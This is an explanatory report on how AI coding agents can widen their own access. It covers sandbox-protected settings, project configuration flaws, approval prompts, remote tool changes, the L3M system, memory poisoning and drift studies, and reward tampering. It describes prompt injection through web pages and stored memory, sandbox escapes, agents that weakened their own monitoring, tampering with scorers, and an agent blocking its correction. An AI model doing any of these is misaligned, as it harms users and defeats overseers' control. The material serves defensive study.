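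The matrix then leaks the right that stands for the machine's final state exactly when the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict, for every machine, whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every matrix. There is even a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide the safety of every starting matrix.

The question is decidable if each command performs only one operation, but few real systems are that simple, since even creating a file and naming its owner takes two operations. It is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects. In that case it is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the system. Real computers have limited storage, so safety is decidable for them in principle, but that does little to make deciding it practical.

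Safety is much easier to decide for some systems. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, though neither overturns the main result. They also questioned its definition of a leak, which counts deleting a right and then putting it back, because the cell lacked the right a moment earlier. They argued that it makes more sense to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. This question can also cover a single subject and object, such as whether a given agent can ever use a given release key. They proved that this question is undecidable too.

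Their paper also has an example that anyone can work out by reading the commands. Alice owns a file called myFile, but nobody has the right to read it. The only command that grants this right requires the person granting it to have it already, so nobody can ever read the file.

Designers can still prove that particular systems are safe. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to ambiguity in programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can write a grammar for one language and prove that the grammar is unambiguous. Similarly, a designer can choose a set of commands for which safety is easy to prove, for instance by leaving out any command that lets an agent add rights to its own row.

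An ordinary developer's computer is very different from such a system. A coding agent can write new programs and run them, and much of the other software on the computer reads project files. Vendors can't realistically list every way an agent could use a writable folder to gain broader permissions, so they block writes to the files they know to be dangerous.

### Protected settings

Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write to the working folder, but blocks writes to certain files inside it. These include Claude Code's settings, its skills, the file that lists its tool servers, and its hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments. Anthropic blocks these writes because a command could otherwise use them to grant itself permissions, or to add a hook or tool server that runs outside the sandbox.

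The list also covers files that other programs act on, such as the scripts a terminal runs when it starts and the settings folders of common code editors. Users can't exempt any of these paths by adding them to the list of writable folders or by writing an approval rule. They can remove the protection only by turning off the sandbox's file limits altogether.

Anthropic warns against letting commands write anywhere when the user doesn't trust the work. Such a command can change a startup script or Claude Code's own settings and so "widen its own access on the next run". It may look harmless when it runs, because the extra access comes only when another command reads or runs the changed file. Tighter network limits reduce the risk but don't remove it, since they apply only to commands inside the sandbox.

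Permission to write to a whole folder can be too broad. Git, the standard version control program, saves work in a folder called .git, but the same folder can hold hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. When Claude works in a linked copy of a repository, the sandbox lets it write to the shared .git folder but blocks changes to the hooks and the configuration file.

OpenAI's Codex has a blunter rule that makes the .git, .agents and .codex folders, and everything in them, read-only inside a writable workspace. If .git only points to a folder elsewhere, that folder becomes read-only too. This rule is simpler to check, but ordinary commits can't run inside the sandbox because they have to write to .git.

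NVIDIA's AI red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, lists blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are, as a mandatory control. It recommends this in addition to blocking writes outside the workspace.

### Settings that come with the project

It also matters who wrote a setting. Claude Code combines settings from the user, the user's organisation and the project. Project settings are files that arrive with the code, so a stranger may have written them.

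Anthropic therefore ignores some project settings that would loosen the sandbox. A project can't turn off the file limits, and it can't authorise the sandbox's network proxy to send the user's real credentials to a server. But any settings source, including a project, can block sandboxed commands from reading a credential file, and no other source can remove that block.

Users can list commands that run outside the sandbox, and a project's own settings can add to that list unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could also allow commands that failed in the sandbox to run again outside it, even if the user had forbidden this.

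The list of exempt commands can create a confused deputy by itself. Anthropic points out that some tools read their instructions from a file in the working folder. If the user exempts such a tool, Claude can write that file and then run the tool with the user's full access. The exempt tool then plays the same role as the build server in the BUILD command case.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in how Claude Code loaded project settings, which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who had only downloaded a project to review a change could end up running an attacker's hook. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs a project's configuration.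 Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

In these cases, the attacker wrote the project's files, and the agent didn't need to do anything wrong. But an agent can also write such files. If it adds a settings file to a shared project and someone merges the change, the agents of everyone who downloads the project may load that file. The trust prompt offers only limited protection, because users who already trust a project have little reason to reread its settings after every update.

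### Approvals that change the rules

An agent that can't edit its policy file can still ask a person to change the rules. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code needs access to a new internet domain, the user can allow it for the session or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a permanent rule in the user's settings. A user who picks the second option has edited the policy at the agent's request, perhaps without realizing it.

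In coding agents, the right to answer a permission prompt implicitly includes the right to change the policy. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) contrasts this with older access control systems, which separate the right to use a permission from the right to grant it to others. Those systems also limit which permissions an administrator may grant, and some record who granted each one. In System R, an early database system, only the person who granted a privilege could revoke it. The paper also cites a demonstration that text in a project can steer an agent into proposing an overly broad rule, which a person then approves and the program saves.

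A saved approval rule can permit more than the user expects. In Claude Code, a rule that approves a command also approves running it again outside the sandbox if it fails inside it. A developer who saves a rule because they are tired of approving a download command may therefore also waive the sandbox's file and network limits for that command. Users are unlikely to catch many such cases, since Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

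In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to sandbox it, so a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can lead to a command running unsandboxed. The first version of Claude Cowork avoided this problem by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, with nothing outside that could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside because any failure in the virtual machine made the product unusable, but kept code execution inside.

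Some research systems restrict changes to the policy that governs an agent. According to *When Answering Is Administering*, Progent checks that its own policy updates only narrow what the agent may do, while SAGA and CapScope keep the policy or the agent's access rights where the agent can't reach them. A rule that only allows narrowing is easy to justify but inconvenient, because agents often need wider access halfway through a job. Someone then has to decide whether to grant it, which brings back the problem of careless approvals.

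### Tools that change after approval

Agents often get new tools, such as one that looks up customer records, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. If a tool runs on the user's own computer, the user can inspect its code and keep it at a fixed version. A remote tool runs on somebody else's server, and Anthropic warns that its behaviour can change at any time after the user approves it.

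Such a change would not show up in the access matrix. The agent still has permission to call a tool with the same name, but the call now does something else. Whoever controls the server can in effect change part of the agent's permissions without touching a file on the user's computer, so protected folders don't prevent it.

Anthropic continues to review the tools in its own directory. It advises users to treat all other tools as untrusted and to try them first on fake data, somewhere a malicious tool can do little harm. A trial can expose a tool that is malicious from the start, but a tool that behaves well during the trial can still change later.

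Approval rules may also depend on a tool's own description. OpenAI's Codex always asks the user before calling a tool labeled "destructive". This works when tools are labeled accurately, but the developer of a malicious tool could leave the label off. Other checks might still catch the tool.

Permission to contact a website has a similar weakness because, as Anthropic concluded from a flaw in Claude Cowork, it covers every function the site offers. Cowork had to be able to reach Anthropic's own servers to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that permitted connection to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own access token.

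That attack leaked data, but the same reasoning applies to writes. An agent allowed to contact a service that can delete records may, in effect, be allowed to delete them.

### L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Amazon for running agents that goes further than the commercial products. It is designed on the assumption that an attacker has already taken control of the model, and is meant to limit the hijacked model to what the agent's recorded rights, called its grant, allow.

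In L3M, a human issues the root grant. When an agent starts, L3M creates a software token for each right in its grant, and every operation on files, networks or other programs requires the matching token. An agent can create other agents and pass on some of its rights, but it can't grant rights to itself. L3M refuses any request to give a new agent a right that the requesting agent lacks. The grants are in records that the agent never writes, and its file tools reject any path that leads to the folder where L3M keeps copies.

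L3M has no command that lets an agent add a right to its own row of the access matrix, so the researchers didn't have to solve the general safety problem. They proved that agents can't grant rights to themselves, and that the rights of every agent in a family tree stay within a limit set by the root grant, plus some additions for each ancestor's own mail and work folders. The limit doesn't cover rights that a human adds later.

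Agents in L3M can also write their own tools in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Each tool must declare the kinds of access it uses, and L3M won't load a tool that uses any kind it hasn't declared. The tool then gets only tokens that come from the agent's existing grant. An agent can use a new tool to automate work it was doing by hand, but the tool can't reach anything the agent couldn't reach before.

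In L3M, whether a tool's calls need review depends on the kinds of access the tool uses. The tool's author can label the calls as harder to undo than those kinds of access imply, but not as easier. A malicious author therefore can't avoid review by leaving off a warning label, which might be possible under Codex's rule.

L3M also deals directly with relying programs. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building software, but L3M won't run the file until a human approves it. The approval applies to a cryptographic fingerprint of the Makefile and the scripts it calls, so it lapses if the agent changes a single character in any of them. In the earlier example, the build server would run the agent's release script only if a developer had approved that version.

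This takes time, because someone has to reread the file after every edit. For larger builds, Eisenach and colleagues suggest splitting the work between two agents. One can write and compile a program but not run it, and the other can run the program but not change it. Compiling can execute code, so the first agent still needs a sandbox for that step.

The researchers openly list the limits of their proofs. They proved properties of individual checks but only argued informally that the checks together make the system secure. They also didn't prove that a malicious tool is harmless while L3M loads it. If a human gives an agent an unrestricted command line, the agent could edit its own grant with a single command. By default a reviewer model examines that command first, but there is no other safeguard. Even without such access, a hijacked agent can still ruin anything its grant allows it to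 change.

L3M is therefore good evidence that designers can build a system in which agents don't widen their own rights. It is weaker evidence about ordinary coding agents, whose users expect to run any command-line program.

### How well the protections have worked

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, Pillar Security, July 2026) reported seven boundary failures in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Most occurred because trusted software outside the sandbox later relied on files that the agent could write.

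The vendors fixed five of the seven flaws. Google judged the other two, both in Antigravity, hard to exploit and lowered their severity ratings. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar sells a product that monitors for this kind of problem, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the vendors' patches are good evidence that most of the flaws were real.

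These failures are the best support so far for the second version of the claim, that designs don't account for who later relies on what an agent wrote. Four widely used products had sandboxes, and in each the designers missed a way for permitted actions to have effects outside the sandbox.

"Ignore" is too strong, given the protected paths and the patches. The weakness is that the vendors' defences mostly depend on knowing in advance which files are dangerous. A list of protected paths can include Git's hooks and popular editors' settings, but not every script that some company's server runs at night.

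Other checks don't necessarily fill that gap. Codex can send requests for approval to a second model, whose instructions include looking for lasting damage to security. But OpenAI says this model reviews only actions that already need approval. Editing a release script inside the workspace normally doesn't, so Codex makes the edit without extra review.

The claim is therefore fairly accurate for project files but much less accurate for the agent's own settings, because Claude Code and Codex both protect their settings files more strictly than almost anything else in the workspace. That protection is also evidence against the third version of the claim, that an agent's own controls are the least protected things it can write to.

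Agents can also weaken controls other than settings files, such as monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), and said it was making the monitoring harder for models to disable.

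Protecting Codex's own settings folder would have prevented this only if the monitoring code had also been out of the agents' reach. A filter for hostile text would probably have found nothing to block, because the agents were misreading ordinary instructions.

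## Memory that an agent writes and later reads

Agent memory is text or records that an agent stores in one session and reads in a later one. A vendor can protect a settings file by stopping the agent from writing to it, but the same rule would make memory useless. In the systems researchers have tested, the agent usually saves to memory without asking the user. Memory is therefore more likely than settings files to be the least protected thing an agent can write to.

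### Kinds of memory

The simplest kind of memory is a notes file. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps its memory in plain text files that it reads and edits directly. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT similarly keep a list of facts about the user, and the whole list goes into the context.

A retrieval store can hold far more than fits in the context, so the system fetches only the records that seem relevant. A basic version cuts past conversations into short pieces and fetches the ones closest in meaning to the user's latest message. Mem0, a widely used memory program, uses a separate language model to reduce each exchange to short facts, then merges these with the old facts and resolves contradictions.

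Some agents also save skills and experience, such as a summary of strategies that worked or a full record of a past task and the feedback on it. Agents that work for days or run on a schedule save the state of the task, such as a plan and a list of finished steps.

In May 2026, Anthropic warned that a growing share of what agents read persists across sessions. Its examples were product memory, the CLAUDE.md file of standing instructions, attached workspaces, and the state folders of scheduled and long-running agents. If an injection gets into any of these, the agent loads it again each time it starts. Anthropic compared this to how an intruder tries to keep access to a computer after a restart.

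### From a write to a read

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, described memory with three functions. Let M be the stored records and U everything the agent receives in one session, including attached documents. A writer W chooses what to save, so the memory becomes

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session with new input U′, a retriever R picks out records and the model G produces the response:

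y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

A malicious document in U can affect the response through M′ without appearing in U′, so a filter that checks only what arrives in the later session will miss it.

An example adapted from *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to one note in a system with no defences. A user asks an agent to look up her dentist. One of the web pages the agent finds also contains an instruction to forward her saved files to an outside address.

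1. **Write.** The agent, or a separate model that watches the conversation, summarises what it learned. The summary includes the instruction, now in the agent's own words.
2. **Store.** The system saves the summary next to the user's real preferences. It doesn't record that part of the summary came from a stranger.
3. **Retrieve.** Weeks later, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to her sister. The note is about the dentist, so the system fetches it.
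4. **Use.** The note enters the context as something the agent already knows. The agent sends the email and may also forward the files.

The last step can also bypass defences that work within a single session. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that memory often goes into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the start of the context. Developers train models to trust that block more than a tool's output, so a stranger's text can gain trust by passing through memory.

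### Poisoning

In memory poisoning, an outsider gets text into an agent's memory and the agent later treats it as its own knowledge. Das and colleagues tested this on a simulated email assistant. The attacker could only send the user an email, which the assistant read once. Up to 100 ordinary sessions followed before the user raised a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The attack succeeded if the assistant then sent the user's private details to the attacker.

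An automated search wrote the emails. In each of up to 40 rounds, it tried eight variants and kept the better ones. The researchers then tested the best email on new cases, using 60 runs for each figure. They measured usefulness as the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 ordinary sessions, both with no defence and with a rule that the assistant saves nothing from a session in which it has read untrusted material.

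| Memory design | Attack success, no defence | Usefulness, no defence | Attack success, with the rule | Usefulness, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts | 85% | 74% | 0% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 94% | 5% | 66% |
| Retrieval from past conversations | 85% | 99% | 5% | 71% |
| Recent history kept in context | 100% | 86% | 0% | 57% |

These figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday risk, because the attacker knew the assistant's instructions and memory design. The results also depend heavily on the model. When Jiang and colleagues ran the benchmark on other models without defences, the attack never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 in any memory design, but it succeeded against Kimi K2.5 in 80% of cases in two of the designs.

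A model that resists this attack may still save false memories. Pulipaka and colleagues paired documents with false memories to make 700 test cases, all using the same reusable attack text. In 500 cases the memory concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's behaviour, and in the other 200 it concerned actions the agent should take. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about preferences or behaviour and 91.5% of those about actions. Sonnet 4.6 saved 64% and 6.5%, respectively.

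The researchers then tested how saved memories affected new sessions. The memory system retrieved them for at least 90% of requests on a related subject but at most 18% of unrelated ones. Once a false memory about actions was in the agent's context during a related task, it changed what the agent did in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The full attack, from document to harmful action, had a success rate of 3% to 66% on related tasks. A poisoned record is therefore much more dangerous if the attacker can guess what the user will ask about.

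Telling models not to save memories from documents helped some of them a great deal, but not reliably. An optimised instruction cut Kimi K2.6's rate of saving false memories about preferences and behaviour to 6%, but an attack tuned against that instruction raised the rate to 65%.

### Drift

An agent's own records can gradually make its behaviour worse without any attacker, a problem called drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes repeated summarising as one cause, since each summary loses detail and the next is made from what is left. An agent can also save a clumsy workaround and keep using it long after a better method is available.

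Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software problems three times and save summaries of the strategies that worked. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. Nobody had planted anything in its memory, and the model's weights had not changed.

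Another experiment showed that drift can depend on a single bad lesson. It simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

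Shao and colleagues also reported that leading models acted against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases when their memory contained certain past experiences, and never when it didn't. This is weaker evidence of drift because the researchers wrote those experiences by hand for 40 test cases. The result shows that misleading records can cause bad decisions, but not how often an agent would write such records itself.

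Telling the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

Counting an agent's mistakes over time is a poor way to measure drift, since its work may also be getting harder. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) saw this problem in *Remembering More, Risking More* when they ran an email agent on a real Enron mailbox from the period before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory.

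They therefore froze copies of an agent's memory at different stages and gave each copy the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record. In two simulated offices, agents that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of about 30% to 50% as their memories grew. An agent that mainly used recent records stayed at about 10% to 20%. The researchers had chosen requests likely to cause trouble, so the trend is more informative than the rates.

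One example shows how harmless records can combine into a false one. An assistant handled two emails saying that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It saved a summary giving a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, a figure that neither email supported.

Memory doesn't always make an agent less safe. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) compared clean and poisoned memory over 20 sessions. Clean memory slightly improved safety on the study's measure, to about 114% of its starting level, while poisoned memory cut it to 19% within five sessions. Drift occurs in some systems, but the evidence that it is widespread is weaker than the evidence for poisoning.

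Deleting records can also cause drift. If a system keeps only memories that help it finish tasks, it may drop a warning not to run users' code outside a sandbox, as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Restoring an old copy of the memory would bring the warning back but also erase anything useful the agent had learned since. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists this as an open problem, along with distinguishing legitimate learning from changes an attacker caused.

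### Binding a record to its origin

Anthropic expects more systems to check saved material with a classifier when a session starts. Louck's results give reason to doubt that this will be enough. He tested a language model that scored how malicious memories looked after the attacks had gone through steps that hid their origin. When he set the threshold to allow every legitimate action, 26% of attacks also succeeded. Settings that kept the attack success rate below 5% allowed at most a third of legitimate actions.

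Louck calls these steps laundering and describes three kinds. The agent can rewrite a stranger's text in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat what a stranger supplied, or an attacker can plant the same falsehood in several places so that it seems well supported.

His defence, TMA-NM, classifies each record by the channel it came through, regardless of its wording. A monitor outside the model labels the record when the agent saves it. Records from the user or a trusted tool can justify actions with real consequences, such as making payments, changing settings or sending data. The agent's own notes can only inform answers. Outside material has no authority, though it may still appear in an answer along with its source.

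Anything made from untrusted material is also labeled untrusted, including the agent's summaries and the output of a trusted tool that received such material. This resembles Biba's low-water mark, except that the label stays with the record after the session ends.

Before a consequential action, the monitor checks where the important value, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. If it came from an untrusted record, the action goes ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. Each approval works only once, and changing the recipient cancels it.

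In the dentist example, the agent's note would be labeled untrusted because part of it came from a web page. If the agent tried to forward the files, the monitor would detect that the recipient's address came from that note and block the action unless the user approved it. The agent could still email the sister because the user typed her address. But the check might miss a false phone number from the web page, since the number would be in the body of the email and the check covers values such as the recipient.

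Louck verified the rules with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach. He checked a system with three memory slots and at most two sessions. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted record caused a consequential action without the required confirmation. When he turned off the origin labels, the checker found a way to break the rule. He also used the checker to show that no single step can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. He argued, partly by hand, that this holds for any number of records and sessions.

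The proof assumes that the monitor labels every channel correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will treat the tool's false records as trusted. Requiring two sources limits the damage. In Louck's tests, attacks failed when one source was compromised but succeeded 67% of the time when two independent sources were compromised. The monitor also has to identify which record a value came from. In some of the tests it did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

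None of 4,032 attacks succeeded in the main test across models, and the agents completed 95.9% of ordinary tasks, the same as without the defence. When Louck removed the option to confirm actions with independent sources, the completion rate fell to 77%. The high rate therefore depends on having such sources, and Louck doesn't know how often they exist in practice. A company paying an invoice may be able to check the account number against a supplier register and a bank, but a private user usually can't and would have to approve more actions personally. False memories can still bias the agent's answers and recommendations, which the defence doesn't try to prevent.

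### Hiding untrusted records from the agent

Louck's defence lets the model read untrusted records but limits what it can do because of them. Jiang and colleagues' system, PerMIT, keeps such records out of the model's context until someone approves them.

The main model, which plans the work and calls tools, can read its own notes, text the user typed and values someone has approved. All outside material, including all tool output, goes into a separate untrusted store. A second model can search that store but can't use tools. The main model receives only a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the stored text.

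The main model can pass a handle to a tool, such as for the body of an email. A confirmation gate then shows the exact text and its source. If the user or an automated checker approves, PerMIT creates a trusted copy for use with that tool and leaves the original in the untrusted store.

The dentist's web page and any summary of it would therefore go straight into the untrusted store. When the user later asks the agent to send the phone number to her sister, the main model requests the number and gets a handle. It then calls the email tool with the sister's address and the handle. Before the email goes out, the user sees the text behind the handle, so she can approve it if it is the phone number and reject it if it is the planted instruction. The main model never reads the instruction, so it isn't prompted to forward the files.

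Jiang and colleagues proved two properties. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting point, user input and random choices but possibly different untrusted content. Write DT for the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and Beh for the main model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then:

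DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

A stranger's text can influence the agent only through changes that appear in the record of displays and decisions, so an investigator can look there for the cause of an attack.

The researchers checked the proofs for the single-user core in Lean, and the proofs cover runs of any length. Both assume that the system labels records by their source, never alters a stored record and displays exactly what it will use. The first also assumes that whoever approves a value for a tool intends that use. An approval remains valid for the same value and tool in later tasks, even where it no longer makes sense.

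Proving that a defence works also doesn't guarantee that the software implements it correctly. Das and colleagues had proved that one of their defences blocks the email attack by stopping an agent from sending anything after it has read untrusted material. Jiang and colleagues found that one email search tool in the benchmark's code didn't report to this defence when it had read such material. With the model GLM-5, 10% of attacks succeeded in two memory designs.

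PerMIT recorded no successful attacks on the email benchmark with any of three automated checkers at the gate. This is weak evidence that the checkers are good, because at most 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate approved everything. Most of the protection came from keeping the untrusted text away from the main model. The researchers did not try attacks tuned to fool the checkers.

How much the gate reduces usefulness depends on who operates it. With a gate that always decided correctly, the four main models averaged 89% to 97% on ordinary tasks. When each model checked its own requests, they averaged 83% to 93%, and the gate wrongly rejected about 9% to 14% of harmless requests. One small checker lowered Kimi K2.5's score from 91% to 71%. The researchers did not measure how long people would take to review requests. Claude Code users rarely refuse a permission prompt, so a person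 might well approve a planted instruction out of habit.

PerMIT can also let users share notes. Once ten other users have approved a note for a tool, it becomes available for that tool without another check. In a test, none of 12 malicious notes received enough approvals, but the approval requirement may also have excluded useful notes. On telecoms support tasks, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65 with no shared notes, 0.80 with the approved notes and 0.88 with an unfiltered set. The two sets differed in content and length, so filtering may not explain the whole gap between them.

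### Temporary sessions

A simpler answer to both poisoning and drift is to keep nothing between sessions. The code environment on claude.ai already works this way, and Anthropic considers the potential damage minimal. Anthropic also notes a drawback, which is that Claude has no persistent workspace there. An agent that starts afresh each time has to ask for the user's preferences again, can't learn from its mistakes and can't continue a job that takes several days.

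Without memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 18% on ordinary tasks in Das and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5-mini averaged 14%. These figures exaggerate the loss for many users, because six of the seven kinds of task needed memory. Someone who mostly asks unrelated questions would lose much less.

Temporary sessions also don't stop some attacks. A malicious email can still make an agent leak data during the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent edits a release script in a shared project, the edit remains after the session ends, and the build server will still run the edited script.

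Systems can also save some things and discard others. The rule in the table above, which makes only the riskier sessions temporary, stopped nearly all the attacks. But an email assistant reads untrusted material in most of its sessions, so it would rarely remember anything. Another rule saves only what the user typed. When the assistant retrieved memories from past conversations, this rule cut attack success against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85% to 5%, while usefulness fell only from 99% to 89%. The loss was mostly in tasks that involved recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestions, where success dropped from 95% to 25%. A user who had worked out a plan with the assistant would have to retype the plan to save it.

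## Reward tampering: changing how one is scored

Developers train many agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scorer turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An agent that can change the scorer can therefore influence how training changes its behaviour, as well as how well it appears to perform.

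*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward a designer intends from the reward the agent receives. The designer expects the two to match as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent not editing the scoring program. An agent tampers when it breaks one of those conditions, which may let it score well without doing the task.

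Whether an action is tampering depends on what the designer assumed. If a developer asks a coding agent for better tests, rewriting a test is part of its job, but the same edit is tampering if the test is there to grade the agent. A reviewer reading a log of the agent's actions can't tell which it was without knowing what the test was for.

An agent can also get an undeserved score without tampering. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which an AI system kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The scorer worked as written but rewarded the wrong thing. Researchers call this gaming, and often use "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering. A better reward function would have fixed the boat race, but an agent that can tamper can get an undeserved score even when the reward function is perfect.

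### The scoring code, its inputs and the people behind it

The most direct kind of tampering changes the reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues pointed out that a capable game-playing agent might use it to set its own score. A coding agent could do the equivalent by rewriting the tests so that they always pass.

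An agent can also change the information the reward function receives without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might discover a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. A coding agent might forge the log file from which the scorer counts completed jobs. Everitt and colleagues also classed this as a kind of gaming, because the function stays the same but receives false information, so the line between gaming and tampering isn't perfectly sharp.

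Developers train many reward functions on human ratings, so an agent can influence its score by influencing the raters. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant whose developer trains it to maximise user satisfaction, and which might learn over time to make its users easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues counted this as tampering with the reward function, because the ratings determine what the function becomes. It is a separate problem for access control, since the assistant needs permission only to talk to its user.

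### Following the arrows from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues analysed reward tampering using causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of decision problems. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, while a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

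An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. For a coding agent, the designer wants this path:

action → state of the code → reward

If the agent can edit the scorer, the diagram has another path:

action → reward function → reward

The diagram shows that a motive to tamper is possible, but can't prove that the agent has one. For example, if the scorer already gives full marks for everything, the agent gains nothing by editing it. The diagrams are more useful for ruling motives out, because if no path passes through the reward function, the agent has no reason to change it, however capable it is. Everitt and colleagues therefore tried to design agents whose diagrams lack that path.

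### Judging the future by today's reward function

One such design depends on which reward function the agent uses when it plans. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t, θₜ the reward function in force at that step, and r(Sₜ; θₜ) the reward it gives. Suppose the agent is choosing an action at step k and the last step is m. A standard agent maximises

E[ Σ r(Sₜ; θₜ) ], summed over t = k+1 to m

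where E stands for the expected value. A current-reward agent maximises

E[ Σ r(Sₜ; θₖ) ], summed over the same steps.

The standard agent values each future step by the reward function that will be in force at that step, while the current-reward agent values every future step by θₖ, the function in force when it makes the decision. Nothing it does now can change θₖ, so it gains nothing by making a later function give higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues traced the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite all of their own code.

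Suppose a coding agent has ten steps left. It can fix one bug per step, and the scorer gives one point per fix. It can instead spend the first step editing the scorer, which earns no points but makes every later fix worth ten.

| Plan | Bugs fixed | Total for a standard agent | Total for a current-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix bugs at every step | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Edit the scorer, then fix bugs | 9 | 90 | 9 |

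The standard agent edits the scorer. The current-reward agent counts each of the nine later fixes as one point, so editing the scorer would only waste a step.

Even a small multiplier can give the standard agent a reason to tamper. With n steps left and a multiplier of c, tampering yields more reward if c(n − 1) > n. With ten steps left, any multiplier above about 1.11 is enough. Tampering never yields more with only one step left, because the agent has no time to collect the multiplied reward.

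This example is mild because the company still gets nine fixes. If the edited scorer gave ten points per step whatever the agent did, the standard agent could make no fixes and still score 90.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related 2016 proof by Everitt and three co-authors that letting an agent modify itself is harmless exactly when it evaluates the future with its current utility function, the measure of how good it considers an outcome. "Harmless" here means that the agent won't corrupt the goal it already has, so the result doesn't protect against harm from an agent that was given the wrong goal.

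Current-reward planning also doesn't stop an agent from feeding false information to an unchanged scorer. If the current reward function counts completed jobs in a log, forging the log raises the score it gives. Everitt and colleagues discussed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera lens still has the information to work out that no diamond is there. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and an agent could exploit any beliefs the function misreads.

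### When the agent resists correction

A current-reward agent may try to keep a faulty reward function. Suppose the scorer gives one point for every bug report the agent closes, even if the bug is still there, and nothing for a real fix. The developer notices and plans to correct the scorer after the third step, so that it gives one point per real fix and nothing for closing reports. The agent has ten steps and can use the first to block the correction.

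The result depends on whether the agent considers that the correction will change its later behaviour. If it does, it expects to close only three reports before the correction makes it switch to fixing bugs, which has no value by its current standard.

| Agent | Expected total if it allows the correction | Expected total if it blocks the correction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 9 | Allows |
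| Current-reward, anticipates its own change | 3 | 9 | Blocks |
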